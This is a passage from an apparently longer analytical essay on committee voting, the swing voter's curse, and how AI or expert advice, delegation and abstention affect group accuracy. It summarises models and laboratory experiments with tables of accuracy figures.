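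The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. For seven members, the AI with 70% accuracy raises the committee's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point if they use its advice in the best common way, and lowers it by ten points if they obey. If those are the only two possibilities, the AI should speak only if the chance of good use is above about 98%. So silence can be better even when the members are unlikely to obey, because the committee already has most of the information it needs.

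### Many voters who privately ask the same AI

An AI can have the same effect without addressing the group. Suppose that *k* of fifteen voters each consult the same AI in private and vote as it recommends, while the others vote by their own signals. If the AI is right, the group needs only 8 − k correct votes from the other 15 − k. If the AI is wrong, it needs eight correct votes from them. The group's accuracy is therefore

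q · P(at least 8 − k of 15 − k are right) + (1 − q) · P(at least 8 of 15 − k are right).

The table gives the results when each voter's own signal is right 65% of the time.

| Voters who follow the AI | AI right 55% | AI right 70% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 88.2% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 85.7% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
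| 5 | 66.5% | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 60.4% | 73.5% | 91.1% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 70.9% | 90.3% |
| 8 or more | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

With the 70% AI, one follower helps the group slightly, but a second harms it. Each follower becomes more accurate, going from 65% to 70%, but the group suffers because followers share the AI's errors. When five voters follow the AI and it is wrong, the group can be right only if at least eight of the other ten voters are right, which happens 26% of the time. Overall, a group with five followers is right 77.5% of the time. If each of the five followed a different AI, with the same accuracy but independent errors, the group would be right 91.2% of the time. Different AI models often share errors too, so in practice the result would probably lie between those figures.

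The best number of followers comes from the ideal voting weights. Kawamura and Vlaseros show that it is the largest whole number no greater than

log(q/(1 − q)) / log(p/(1 − p)),

provided this is less than a majority. The ratio is the AI's ideal weight measured in ordinary votes. It is 0.3 for the AI with 55% accuracy, 1.4 for the one with 70% and 3.5 for the one with 90%, so the best numbers of followers are zero, one and three. Since each follower gives the AI one more vote, extra followers give it more influence than its accuracy justifies.

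Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest revealing expert information to only a few members. On a committee, the chair could show the AI's recommendation to one person. This is harder when thousands of people consult a chatbot separately, because none of them can see how many others have asked. The developer may know roughly how many people are asking, but not how many will follow the recommendation. Silence at least prevents the AI's errors from spreading, but it gives up the small gain that would come if the right number of people followed the recommendation.

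### When people are reluctant to contradict an algorithm

The case for silence so far depends on voting. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows that silence can also help someone who decides alone, if a recommendation changes their preferences. A doctor might order an unnecessary test that an algorithm recommends, because missing an illness would look worse after ignoring the recommendation. The doctor may fear a lawsuit, or may feel worse about a loss that following the advice would have prevented.

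Let *u* be the cost of an unnecessary test and *m* the cost of a missed illness. The doctor should skip the test if the probability of illness is no higher than u/(u + m). If the algorithm recommends testing, a doctor who expects an extra penalty *d* for missing an illness against its advice skips the test only if the probability is no higher than

u / (u + m + d).

When *u*, *m* and *d* are equal, this lowers the cutoff from one half to one third. The doctor then follows the algorithm too often and ignores good evidence of their own, such as what they noticed while examining the patient. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

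As a remedy, they consider algorithms that can answer "don't know". With this answer, unlike a forced choice, the doctor learns that the algorithm's evidence is weak and has no recommendation to contradict. If mistakes after a "don't know" carry no extra penalty, the algorithm can always follow a policy that makes the final decision at least as good as the one either the doctor or the algorithm would make alone.

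Silence can help even when the algorithm would otherwise report an exact probability, because a doctor may treat a high risk score as a recommendation to test. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the doctor and the algorithm each have an independent signal between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the probability of illness is the average of the two signals. Both mistakes cause the same loss. If the extra penalty equals that loss, the error rates are as follows.

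| What the doctor sees | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| No risk scores | 37.5% |
| All risk scores | 34.9% |
| Only scores below about 40% or above about 60% | 34.0% |
| All risk scores, without the extra penalty | 33.3% |

Withholding the middle scores removes about half of the harm that the doctor's reluctance causes. This works because these scores give little information about which action is better, and because the doctor understands that a missing score means a middling one. For a doctor who feels no such reluctance, the same policy would raise the error rate from 33.3% to 33.6%. The case for withholding scores therefore depends on evidence that people defer too much. In this example, withholding every score is worse than showing them all.

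### An expert whose client also asks an AI

A human expert may now have to advise people who also consult a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an expert who can predict what a client's personal AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. The client averages the available numbers, giving more weight to the sources they trust more. The expert wants this average to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth.

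Suppose the hospital should order 100 pumps. The client's first guess is also 100, but the AI will predictably recommend 80. Without the AI, the client gives equal weight to their own guess and the expert's number. If the client consults the AI, it gets half of the weight, and the client's guess and the expert's number get a quarter each. If the expert honestly recommends 100, the client orders 100 pumps without the AI and 90 with it. If the client is equally likely to consult the AI or not, the expert does best to recommend 108, which leads to orders of 104 and 92.

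In general, the expert should push against the AI by a multiple of the gap between the target and the AI's number. Let *c* be the probability that the client consults the AI, and let *t* be the AI's weight divided by the combined weight of the expert and the client's own guess. After the best adjustment, the expected squared error is

c(1 − c)t² / ((1 − c)(1 + t)² + c) × (target − AI's number)².

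In the example, *t* is 1 and the error is 40, compared with 50 for the honest recommendation. The error is zero if the client certainly will or certainly won't consult the AI, because the expert can then correct for it exactly. When *t* is 1, the error is largest if the client consults the AI two-thirds of the time.

In this model, the expert has no reason to stay silent. If the expert said nothing, the client who consulted the AI would order about 87 pumps, and the expected squared error would rise to 89. But the model shows a drawback of predictable AI advice, since an expert who expects it may stop giving an honest estimate. If half the members of a committee had asked the same AI, an exaggerated recommendation to everyone would mislead the other half. The method also works for an expert whose target is not the truth. It assumes that clients don't realise what the expert is doing. Asking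 clients whether they have consulted an AI would remove both the uncertainty and the need to exaggerate.

### Stating confidence or speaking after a first vote

If the AI stays silent, voters get none of its information. It might instead make its recommendation less harmful by stating how confident it is. Stating only its overall accuracy is not enough, because the members in Kawamura and Vlaseros's model already know that the public signal is right 70% of the time, and obedient voting is still an equilibrium.

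Confidence in each answer is more useful. Suppose the AI is right 88% of the time on half of the questions and 52% on the other half, while each of the seven members is right 65% of the time on both. If the members follow the AI whenever it speaks, the group is right 70% of the time when the AI always speaks and 80% when it never does. If the AI speaks only on the questions it gets right 88% of the time, the group is right 84% of the time overall.

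The AI could achieve the same result in some cases by stating its confidence each time, if it were well calibrated and members followed it only when it was more confident than they were. They would then ignore it at 52% and follow it at 88%. But they would also follow it at 75%, when their own majority would be right 80.0% of the time. Stated confidence therefore fails when it falls between the accuracy of one member and the accuracy of the group. In that range, the AI would have to stay silent or persuade members to vote by their own evidence, although people naturally trust the better source. McLaughlin and Spiess's model gives another reason for caution, because people may treat a bare probability as a recommendation.

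The AI could also speak after members have voted. Suppose the committee of seven records its votes, keeps the result if the margin is three or more, and lets the AI with 70% accuracy decide if the vote is four to three. The majority in a four-to-three vote is right only 65% of the time, because the other six votes cancel out, so the AI is more likely to be right. A five-to-two majority is right 86% of the time and should stand. Four-to-three splits occur in 41.2% of decisions, and the AI raises accuracy in those cases by five points. Group accuracy therefore rises from 80.0% to 82.1%. For fifteen members, the same rule raises it from 88.7% to 89.7%.

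This procedure is more accurate than silence or any of the equilibria in which the AI speaks first. It gives the same decisions as ideal weights would, so no member has a reason to vote against her own signal. But it requires the AI's errors to be independent of the members' errors. If the AI has learned from the same brochures and reviews as the members, it may be less reliable exactly when they are split.

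The first vote must also be binding when the margin is large. If members hear the AI and then vote again, they can all follow it, and accuracy falls back to 70%. Kawamura and Vlaseros mention another solution, a voting procedure by the economist Shuo Liu. Under it, members vote by their own signals in equilibrium, however good the public information is.

People seem to keep some of their own judgment when they commit to it before hearing advice. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants make a forecast, see numbers that they were told came from AI systems, and then make a final forecast. When participants saw advice from two AIs, their final forecasts gave about 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to one AI and 28% to the other. Average errors also fell after participants saw advice. But no participants received the advice first, so the results do not show that the order made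 the difference. A vote between two options also cannot reflect partial weights, so a committee member who gives the AI slightly more weight than her own evidence will vote the same way as a member who always follows the AI.

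## Tests with human voters: do the less informed abstain, and does it help?

To follow the theory of the swing voter's curse, a person has to see that her vote can do harm even if she thinks it is probably right, and that the harm depends on how the others vote. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to vote on questions with a known answer. In most of these experiments, they also control how good each voter's evidence is.

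### Coloured balls and computer partisans

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey ran the first such experiment with 56 Princeton students and reported it in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005). The students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Both jars held six white balls, plus two red ones in jar 1 and two yellow ones in jar 2. Each voter saw one ball from the picked jar. A coloured ball identified the jar and a white one gave no information, so each voter had a one-in-four chance of being fully informed. Voters could choose either jar or abstain. Each earned 80 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted. In some rounds, the computer added two or four votes for jar 1 to represent partisans.

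Abstention makes these groups much more accurate. When the jars are equally likely and there are no partisans, the group is right 75.7% of the time if everyone with a white ball guesses, and 93.3% of the time if all those voters abstain. When they abstain, the group can be wrong only if all seven balls are white and a coin toss decides.

In equilibrium, 36% of the uninformed voters vote for jar 2 when the computer casts two votes for jar 1, and 76% do when it casts four, which is about enough to cancel the computer's votes. With four computer votes, this raises the group's accuracy to about 85%, compared with 52% if the uninformed voters all abstained.

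The table shows what voters with a white ball did.

| Odds on jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 1 | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted to vote for jar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 91% | under 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Even | 2 | 51% | 6% | 43% | 36% |
| Even | 4 | 19% | 4% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| 5 to 4 | 2 | 63% | 6% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 to 4 | 4 | 38% | 4% | 58% | 73% |

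The students' votes for jar 2 are hard to explain unless they were thinking about the other votes in the count. They chose jar 2 more often as the number of partisans rose, even when jar 2 was less likely to be correct. The economist John Matsusaka had suggested a simpler explanation for abstention than the swing voter's curse, which is that people vote when they feel sure and abstain when they don't. That could account for the high abstention in the first row, but someone who followed this rule would ignore the computer's votes and would never choose jar 2 when jar 1 was the favourite.

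When jar 1 was a 5-to-4 favourite and there were no partisans, everyone with a white ball was uninformed and should have abstained, but 20% of the uninformed votes went to jar 1. The rate was 30% in one session and 10% in the other, and it fell with practice. A group with no partisans and exactly one informed voter should always be right if the rest abstain. In the experiment, such groups were right 87.5% of the time at even odds and 75% of the time when jar 1 was the favourite. The published version of *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) likewise concludes that voters only partly adjust for the curse, but that group accuracy and turnout are still close to the predictions.

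The same team then tested larger groups in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2007). Eighty students at New York University voted in groups of 17 or 21, with zero, six or twelve partisan votes cast by computer. At even odds, the uninformed voters in groups of 21 abstained 83%, 38% and 31% of the time, compared with predictions of 100%, 67% and 31%. When there were partisans, about a fifth of these uninformed voters sided with them, which never helps and was more common than in the small groups.

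A correction to *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2008) shows how such mistakes affected group accuracy. At even odds, groups without partisans were right in all 20 elections. With twelve partisans, they were right every time the partisans' jar was correct, but only half the time when the other jar was correct, where theory predicts 98%. The observed rate in that last case comes from only five elections, so it is very uncertain.

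### When the best-informed member can be wrong

Morton and Tyran tested their three-person committee with 141 participants in Copenhagen. Unlike the informed voters in the jar experiments, even the expert on this committee can be wrong. The groups stayed together throughout, which gave their members a chance to settle on a way of voting. Each member received a hint about which of two boxes held a prize, and everyone knew how accurate all three hints were.

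| Accuracy of the three members | Less accurate members abstained | Predicted group accuracy if all vote | Predicted if one of the best members decides alone | Observed group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 92% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 42% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| 83%, 83%, 79% | 32% | 91% | 83% | 86% |
| 65% each | 7% (all members) | 72% | 65% | 69% |
| 79% each | 6% (all members) | 89% | 79% | 83% |

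When the expert was far ahead, the weaker members nearly always abstained, and the groups were right more often than expected if everyone had voted. But many weaker members also abstained when the expert was right 83% of the time and each of them 79%. At those rates, two weaker members who agree are right 93% of the time, so they should be able to overrule the expert.

It is hard to tell from the table how much this abstention lowered accuracy. Groups whose members had accuracies of 83%, 79% and 79% fell six points short of the best possible result. But groups whose members were each right 79% of the time fell short by about as much, and hardly anyone in them abstained. Some of the gap is due to people voting against their own hints, and some is probably luck. The way the groups voted gives a cleaner estimate. The expert decided alone in 30% of decisions, which gives an accuracy of 83%. Everyone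 followed their own hint in 41%, which gives 90%. In most of the rest, the expert and one weaker member voted, which gives only 81% because a coin toss settles their disagreements. Together, these choices would lower group accuracy from 90% to about 85%.

The groups with two experts are the clearest evidence that people abstain out of habit. If both experts vote, the weaker member's vote matters only when they disagree. If she abstains in that case, a coin toss decides, whereas she is right 79% of the time. She should therefore always vote, and she doesn't have to guess what a second weak member will do. Weaker members still abstained 32% of the time. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow a norm of "letting the experts decide", whether or not it suits the situation.

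Not everyone followed that norm. Among the 72 people who faced both an expert who was much better informed and one who was only slightly better informed, half mostly abstained in the first case and voted in the second, as they should. Another 47% mostly abstained in both. People who had first voted in groups of equals later abstained 83% of the time when there was a strong expert, instead of 93% or more.

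Other experiments changed what people knew about the expert or how the votes were counted. Morton and Tyran (2015), in *Corruption in Committees*, found that non-experts abstained significantly less when the experts might be corrupt and so might not share the non-experts' aims. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, in *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation*, compared majority rule with proportional representation, where votes determine shares of power. Poorly informed people abstained under both systems, but more under proportional representation, as the marginal voter's curse predicts.

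Voters do not always abstain too much. In *Common value elections with private information and informative priors*, Mengel and Rivas (2017) studied voters who began with a reason to favour one option. According to a later review, these voters abstained too little, though the setting was more complicated and people repeatedly showed signs of choosing at random. The norm of deferring to experts therefore seems to be strongest when the group has an obvious expert. If a committee included an AI known to be slightly more accurate than its members, the members might abstain too often for the same reason.

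### Delegating a vote instead of abstaining

Instead of abstaining, a voter could give her vote to an expert she trusts. *Liquid democracy* is a voting system that allows this and lets voters choose a different delegate for each issue. Some online organisations that manage billions of dollars use it. Delegating gives the expert an extra vote, while abstaining gives a little more weight to everyone who still votes.

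Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, compared liquid and direct democracy in theory and in two experiments. In their model, everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. Each non-expert's accuracy is between 50% and the experts' level, and only she knows it.

They prove that delegation can always improve on universal voting in such a group, as long as it has at least two non-experts. If everyone else votes, a member whose evidence is barely better than a coin toss does better to hand her vote to an expert, so universal voting cannot be an equilibrium. McLennan showed that the best way for a common-interest group to vote is always an equilibrium, so the best way must include some delegation and be better than universal voting. This argument does not apply to abstention. If she abstains and the others tie, a coin toss decides the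 outcome, and her own evidence is slightly better than that. Everyone voting can then be an equilibrium, and in some groups no equilibrium with abstention is better.

The proof needs some members to be very poorly informed. In an odd-sized group with one expert, delegation cannot beat universal voting if the two weakest members, when they agree, are more likely to be right than the expert. If the expert is right 70% of the time, this condition holds when everyone else is right more than about 60% of the time. The members of the hospital committee, who are right 65% of the time, should therefore vote rather than delegate to a colleague who is right 70% of the time.

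Even in groups where delegation helps, people should delegate sparingly. Suppose a group of five has an expert who is right 70% of the time, two members who are right 65% and two who are right 55%. The table shows the group's accuracy as members give up their votes, starting with the least accurate.

| Members who give up their vote | They delegate to the expert | They abstain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 71.8% |
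| One | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Two | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Three | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| Four | 70.0% | 70.0% |

One delegated vote helps. A second gives the expert three votes out of five, and the other members' evidence no longer counts for anything. If the two weakest members abstain instead, the expert and the two better-informed members each have one vote, and any two of them can outvote the third. (A single abstention hurts because it leaves an even number of votes, so that ties become possible.)

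### What people did when they could delegate

In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, voted online on which of two boxes held a prize. They were in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. The experts were right 70% of the time, and the other members' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 70%. Some groups could delegate and others could abstain. The best equilibria are only slightly better than universal voting.

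| | Everyone votes | Best use of delegation | Best use of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five | 71.7% | 73.1%, with 22% of non-experts delegating | 72.4%, with 40% abstaining |
| Groups of fifteen | 83.2% | 84.3%, with 16% delegating | 84.9%, with 40% abstaining |

Participants abstained at about the best rate, but they delegated at two to three and a half times the best rate. In a group of five, two delegated votes are enough to give the expert full control. This should happen in about 20% of decisions at the best rate of delegation, but it happens in 58% at twice that rate.

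The group results weakly support the same conclusion. Delegation did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did at least as well as universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the methods usually led to the same decision. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 repeats of the experiment by drawing participants at random, along with all their choices, and looked only at decisions where the methods disagreed. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the repeats with groups of five and 67% with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

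These percentages can make the gap look larger than it is. In the most common result for groups of five, universal voting was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. The two methods disagreed in about a quarter of decisions, so delegation lowered overall accuracy by only about two percentage points. The stronger finding is that people delegated so much that these groups lost the benefit delegation was meant to bring.

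Mooers and colleagues think that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. If a voter is right 55% of the time and the expert 70%, delegating looks sensible, and it would be if they were the only two people in the group. People deciding whether to abstain are more likely to consider who will still be voting. The choices of well-informed participants fit this explanation. In groups of five, people whose evidence was at least 65% accurate delegated 37% of the time but abstained only 9%. People may also underestimate how much evidence is lost when one person casts many votes.

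Two other explanations fit the results less well. Abstaining might seem cowardly in a way that delegating does not, but then people would have abstained too little, and they didn't. Participants might also have wanted to strengthen the experts because they expected too many poorly informed people to vote, but learning after each round how many members had delegated had almost no effect on what they did next.

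If committee members can assign their votes to an AI, they could make the same mistake, with the same effect as when too many voters follow one AI's private advice.

### When people have to judge their own accuracy

Voters in these experiments knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, which real voters rarely do. Mooers and colleagues withheld this information in their second experiment. They recruited 550 people online and showed them 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3% or 5% moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which direction. Participants then chose whether to vote on the group's answer or give up their vote, by delegating in some groups and abstaining in others. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best on the previous 40 tasks, and they always had to vote.

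On the easier version, participants were right 59% of the time on average. Nine per cent were right less than half the time over 120 tasks, so their votes probably made their groups less accurate. The experts were only a little better than the rest, at 63% compared with 58%.

People again delegated much more often than they abstained, and more than twice as often in groups of five. This time, universal voting did best overall. It beat delegation in 87% of simulated repeats for groups of five, 97% for groups of fifteen and 95% for the group of 125. Abstention came close to universal voting but no longer improved on it, doing worse in 58%, 69% and 48% of the repeats for the same group sizes.

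One likely reason is that abstention in the second experiment had little to do with accuracy, so the group lost votes without becoming better informed. In the first experiment, participants knew how accurate their evidence was, and those with weaker evidence abstained more. In the second, a person's actual accuracy barely predicted whether she voted. Her beliefs about how she compared with the experts predicted it much better. Participants were about right on average about their own accuracy, but they overestimated the experts, thinking they were right 71% of the time when the true figure was 63%.

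An AI that decides for itself when to abstain therefore needs good calibration and a realistic idea of how accurate the other voters are. A developer can measure both in advance, which gives an AI an advantage over the people in this experiment.

All of these experiments also gave participants their evidence for free. If evidence takes effort to gather, people may gather less of it when they can rely on an expert. Mooers and colleagues give examples where delegation saves effort but causes so many extra mistakes that the group ends up worse off. Some experiments, such as Grosser and Seebauer's *The curse of uninformed voting* (2016), charge voters for information, but Mooers and colleagues know of none that also lets them delegate.

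### Evidence from real elections

Battaglini and colleagues' 2005 paper describes several cases similar to that of the Illinois voters who skipped a constitutional amendment in 1994. In the 1982 US midterm elections, turnout was on average 3% higher for Senate races than for House races on the same ballot. In seven of the 219 House races studied, the difference was larger than the winner's margin. In California in 1994, 8% of those who voted for governor skipped the state legislative races, and over 35% skipped the votes on whether to keep state supreme court judges. Tiredness doesn't explain this, since only 2% skipped two propositions further down the ballot.

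People probably know less about judges than about governors, so the pattern fits the swing voter's curse. But knowledge and voting can go together for other reasons. For example, people who already plan to vote have more reason to read about the candidates, so the decision to vote may lead to the knowledge.

David Lassen's study of a referendum in Copenhagen avoids this problem. Residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information about the choices, and they were more likely to vote. They had not sought out the information themselves, so this is better evidence that knowledge leads people to vote. Matthew Gentzkow found a related pattern in the United States, where political knowledge and turnout both fell after television arrived.

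Neither study shows why knowledge has this effect. Informed people might vote because they no longer worry about cancelling a better-informed vote, or because they feel more confident. Lassen wrote that his data could not separate these explanations and suggested laboratory experiments, which could later do so by including partisan votes cast by a computer.

Turnout and winning margins alone don't show whether voters respond to their chance of being pivotal either. In the jar experiment, groups with more informed voters had both higher turnout and larger winning margins. A researcher who expected such voters to turn out more in close races might conclude that they ignored their chance of being pivotal, when they were in fact responding to it.

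A better test would be whether other people's knowledge affects a person's decision to vote. McMurray's model implies that someone whose own knowledge stays the same should be less likely to vote if the people around her learn more. If only her own confidence mattered, their knowledge would make no difference.

Even that test would show only why people abstain. To tell whether abstaining helped, researchers would have to know which option was correct, and in most elections nobody can determine that.

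## Experiments with expert advice to a whole committee

Advice to a whole committee can help or harm the group, depending on how readily the members follow it. Kawamura and Vlaseros ran an experiment at the University of Edinburgh to see how people respond to such advice.

### Committees of seven and fifteen

A computer hid a prize in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability, and the committee voted on which box it was. Every member earned 100 points if the majority was right and 5 if it was wrong, regardless of her own vote. As in the model, each private signal was 65% accurate and the public signal was 70% accurate. Only some committees saw the public signal. Again, members could not talk or abstain. The screens labeled the signals "private information" and "public information", so only the stated accuracies indicated which signal was better.

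Each committee played ten rounds with private signals only and then sixty rounds of the main experiment. After every round, members learned where the prize was and how many votes each box had received, so they had many chances to find a better way of voting. Kawamura and Vlaseros had chosen accuracies at which following the expert lowered the committee's chance of finding the prize.

When their own signal disagreed with the expert's, members of the seven-person committees followed their own 35% of the time, and members of the fifteen-person committees 31% of the time. In the most accurate equilibrium, they would have done so 94% and 97% of the time, respectively. The committees of seven made the expert's choice in 98% of rounds and the committees of fifteen in every round, compared with about 67% in the equilibrium.

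Behaviour varied a lot between people. In the committees of fifteen, 23 of the 90 members always followed the public signal and four always followed their own. The averages changed little over the sixty rounds, but members followed the public signal even more often at the start. The first time their own signal disagreed with the public one, only 5 of 42 people in the smaller committees and 13 of 90 in the larger ones followed their own. A hospital committee that chooses a pump supplier once is in a situation more like that first vote than the sixtieth.

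| | Seven members, no expert | Seven members, expert | Fifteen members, no expert | Fifteen members, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed group accuracy | 70.0% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy if all had voted by their own signals | 79.7% | 82.0% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Expert's accuracy in these rounds | – | 72.2% | – | 70.0% |

Hearing the expert lowered the accuracy of committees of fifteen by almost 13 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Committees of seven did slightly better with the expert than without, but that difference was not significant.

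The smaller committees did not lose accuracy because they had been using their own evidence poorly without an expert. Their members had voted against their private signals 15% of the time, although they had no other information. Voting this way lowers a member's accuracy from 65% to about 60%, and a majority of seven such voters is right only about 72% of the time. With an expert, members voted more consistently, and when their private signal agreed with the expert's, about 95% of votes followed the two signals. In the committees of fifteen without an expert, members voted against their signals less often, and a larger group also loses less accuracy from such mistakes.

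Real committees can therefore benefit from an adviser whom ideal committees would be better off without. For an ideal committee, always following the adviser gives better results than deciding without advice only if the adviser's accuracy is above 80.0% with seven members or 88.7% with fifteen. Compared with how the Edinburgh committees actually performed without an expert, these thresholds fall to about 70% and 83%.

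### Why so many members obeyed

A member who understood how the others were voting would have done better to follow their own signal when it contradicted the expert. Suppose everyone in a committee of fifteen voted at the average rates. If a member with a contrary signal found that the others had tied, the expert would be wrong about 92% of the time, because a tie would mean that many others had contrary signals too. In a committee of seven, the figure would be 69%. Kawamura and Vlaseros also conclude that members should have followed their own signals.

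They could learn little about this from experience. At the same rates, a member of a committee of fifteen would see about 26 contrary signals in sixty rounds. With each one, she would have only about a 1 in 160 chance of casting the deciding vote, so she could easily go through the whole experiment without her vote making a difference.

To find out what made the public signal so influential, Kawamura and Vlaseros changed how they presented it to some committees of fifteen. They told these members at the start that the computer would put the prize in the blue box 70% of the time, then showed them only their private signals. This gives a rational voter the same information as a public signal with 70% accuracy. Other committees saw a public signal that was right only 60% of the time, making it less accurate than each member's private signal.

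| What members of fifteen-person committees were given | Followed own signal when it disagreed | Group's choice matched the public information |
|---|---|---|
| Public signal, right 70% of the time | 31% | 100% |
| The same information as starting odds | 60% | 92% |
| Public signal, right 60% of the time | 82% | 74% |

Members trusted their own evidence twice as often when the advice was presented as starting odds, but the advice still influenced the group's decisions almost as much. These committees were right 81% of the time, partly through luck, because the favoured box held the prize in 75% of rounds instead of the expected 70%. After roughly adjusting for that luck, Kawamura and Vlaseros put the figure at 71%.

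With the weaker public signal, members followed their private signals in 90% of all votes, almost the same as the 91% in committees with no public signal. Kawamura and Vlaseros infer that people follow a public signal because it is more accurate than their own, not merely because everyone can see it. The weaker signal may still have done some harm. Members voted against their own signal 18% of the time when the public signal contradicted it, but only 2% when the two agreed. Their mistakes therefore tended to go in the same direction, which makes a majority more likely to be wrong than scattered mistakes do.

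The group's choice matched the weaker public signal 74% of the time, compared with a little over half the time if the committee had ignored it. These committees were right in 75% of rounds, but could have been right in 91% by using their private signals. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only three such committees and the public signal happened to be right only 54% of the time. Still, an AI that is less accurate than each member may make a committee less accurate even when most members ignore it.

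### Underrating the majority

A questionnaire at the end of some sessions points to a simple reason for obedience to the public signal. Members of fifteen-person committees chose how a computer should cast all fifteen votes. It could follow everyone's private signals, which would make the majority right 88.7% of the time, or cast every vote for the public signal. Members chose once for a public signal with 70% accuracy and once for one with 60%, at three times the stakes of an ordinary round.

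Among members who had just voted with the 70% expert, only 40% chose the private signals over that expert, but 82% chose them over the 60% signal. People seem to have compared the public signal with a single private signal, which was right 65% of the time, and overlooked how much more accurate fifteen private signals would be together.

The questionnaire came after the voting, so experience may have affected the answers. Members who had watched their committee follow the expert for sixty rounds had seen little of how a majority performs without one. But even among members who had no experience with an expert, having seen only the weaker public signal, just 24% chose the private signals over a 70% expert.

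In the committees with the 70% expert, a third of the members answered both questions correctly. When their private signal disagreed with the expert's, these members followed their own 46% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Even people who understood the value of a majority sided with the expert about half the time. They may have thought resistance was pointless. Across all three kinds of committee, only 29% of those who answered both questions correctly expected most of their group to prefer the private signals to the 70% expert.

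Kawamura and Vlaseros also consider whether members foresaw how others would vote but failed to see what a tie would reveal about the others' evidence. That mistake would lead members to trust their own signals more in a larger committee. In the experiment, members of the larger committee trusted their own signals slightly less, so the explanation based on the questionnaire fits better.

If this explanation is right, telling a committee how accurate its majority would be without the AI might help, but the experiment did not test this.

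### The order in which people see advice

In *Public Information*, Invernizzi (2020) tested whether people follow public advice because it catches their attention. Her experiment at Columbia University had 157 participants. In the voting sessions, participants formed new committees of five each round. Private signals were right 60% of the time, and the public signal was right 70% of the time in some sessions and 55% in others. The public signal appeared on two large screens at the front of the room, either before or after members saw their private signals.

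When the signals disagreed, members followed the 70% signal 66% of the time, though the best rule for the group is to follow it 37% of the time. They followed the 55% signal 21% of the time, but should have ignored it. Members followed the stronger signal 60% of the time if they saw it first and 76% if they saw it last. For the weaker signal, the difference was 11 percentage points.

Invernizzi also announced some of the public signals with a video of a jumping star and music such as "Eye of the Tiger". People followed these signals about five points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. The effect was larger in the first fifteen rounds, so the novelty probably wore off. As in Edinburgh, members relied less on the stronger public information when it came as starting odds, but the gap was only 14 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

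Other participants saw similar signals but decided alone and were paid for their own decisions. A person deciding alone should always follow the more accurate signal. These participants followed the public signal about as often as committee members did. That was too seldom for someone deciding alone with a 70% signal, and too often for a member of a group. Invernizzi suggests that showing a signal to the whole room may have confused people who were deciding only for themselves. But the similarity is hard to explain if committee members were following the signal to coordinate their votes. The similarity does fit the Edinburgh questionnaire, in which people treated a group decision like a personal one.

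Relying too heavily on the 70% signal lowers these small committees' accuracy only slightly. If five members with 60% accuracy all vote by their own signals, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they all follow the public signal, they are right 70% of the time, and the best common rule gives 71.0%. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to advice, but its committees were too small and poorly informed for a 70% adviser to do them much harm.

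The effect of order is another reason to make a committee's first vote binding if an AI speaks after it. Members who can still change their votes are likely to give more weight to the advice they heard last. If the AI must speak before the vote, it might do better to speak before members look at their own evidence, although even then people in this experiment followed the stronger signal too often.

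### Committees that can talk

Members of the Edinburgh committees could not tell one another their private signals. If they had pooled them honestly, a committee of fifteen would have known to overrule the expert whenever nine or more signals pointed the other way, and it would have been right 89.7% of the time.

Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, found that people share evidence more honestly than standard theory predicts. In their Berlin experiment, 186 people voted in groups of three on whether the state was red or blue. Each person had a private signal that was right 60% of the time and sent the group a message, "red" or "blue", before voting. The payments gave members a reason to mislead one another. Under majority rule, for example, each member earned 40 cents if the group was right and another 10 cents for voting red, whatever the outcome. In other groups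 the amounts were 35 and 15 cents.

Depending on the payments, the voting rule and the signal, between 79% and 96% of messages were truthful. Groups using majority rule chose the option favoured by most of their private signals 68% of the time with the smaller bonus and 67% with the larger one. The most accurate equilibria would have given 62% and 50%. (These figures measure how well the groups used their evidence, and not how often they were right about the state.)

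Breitmoser and Valasek attribute most of this success to people overreacting to new information, treating the latest signal or message as more reliable than it is. People therefore think it important to report their own signal truthfully and to vote with the majority of messages, which happens to help the group. In the researchers' statistical model, ordinary strategic reasoning with random errors accounts for about 40% of behaviour, and adding overreaction raises this to 87%.

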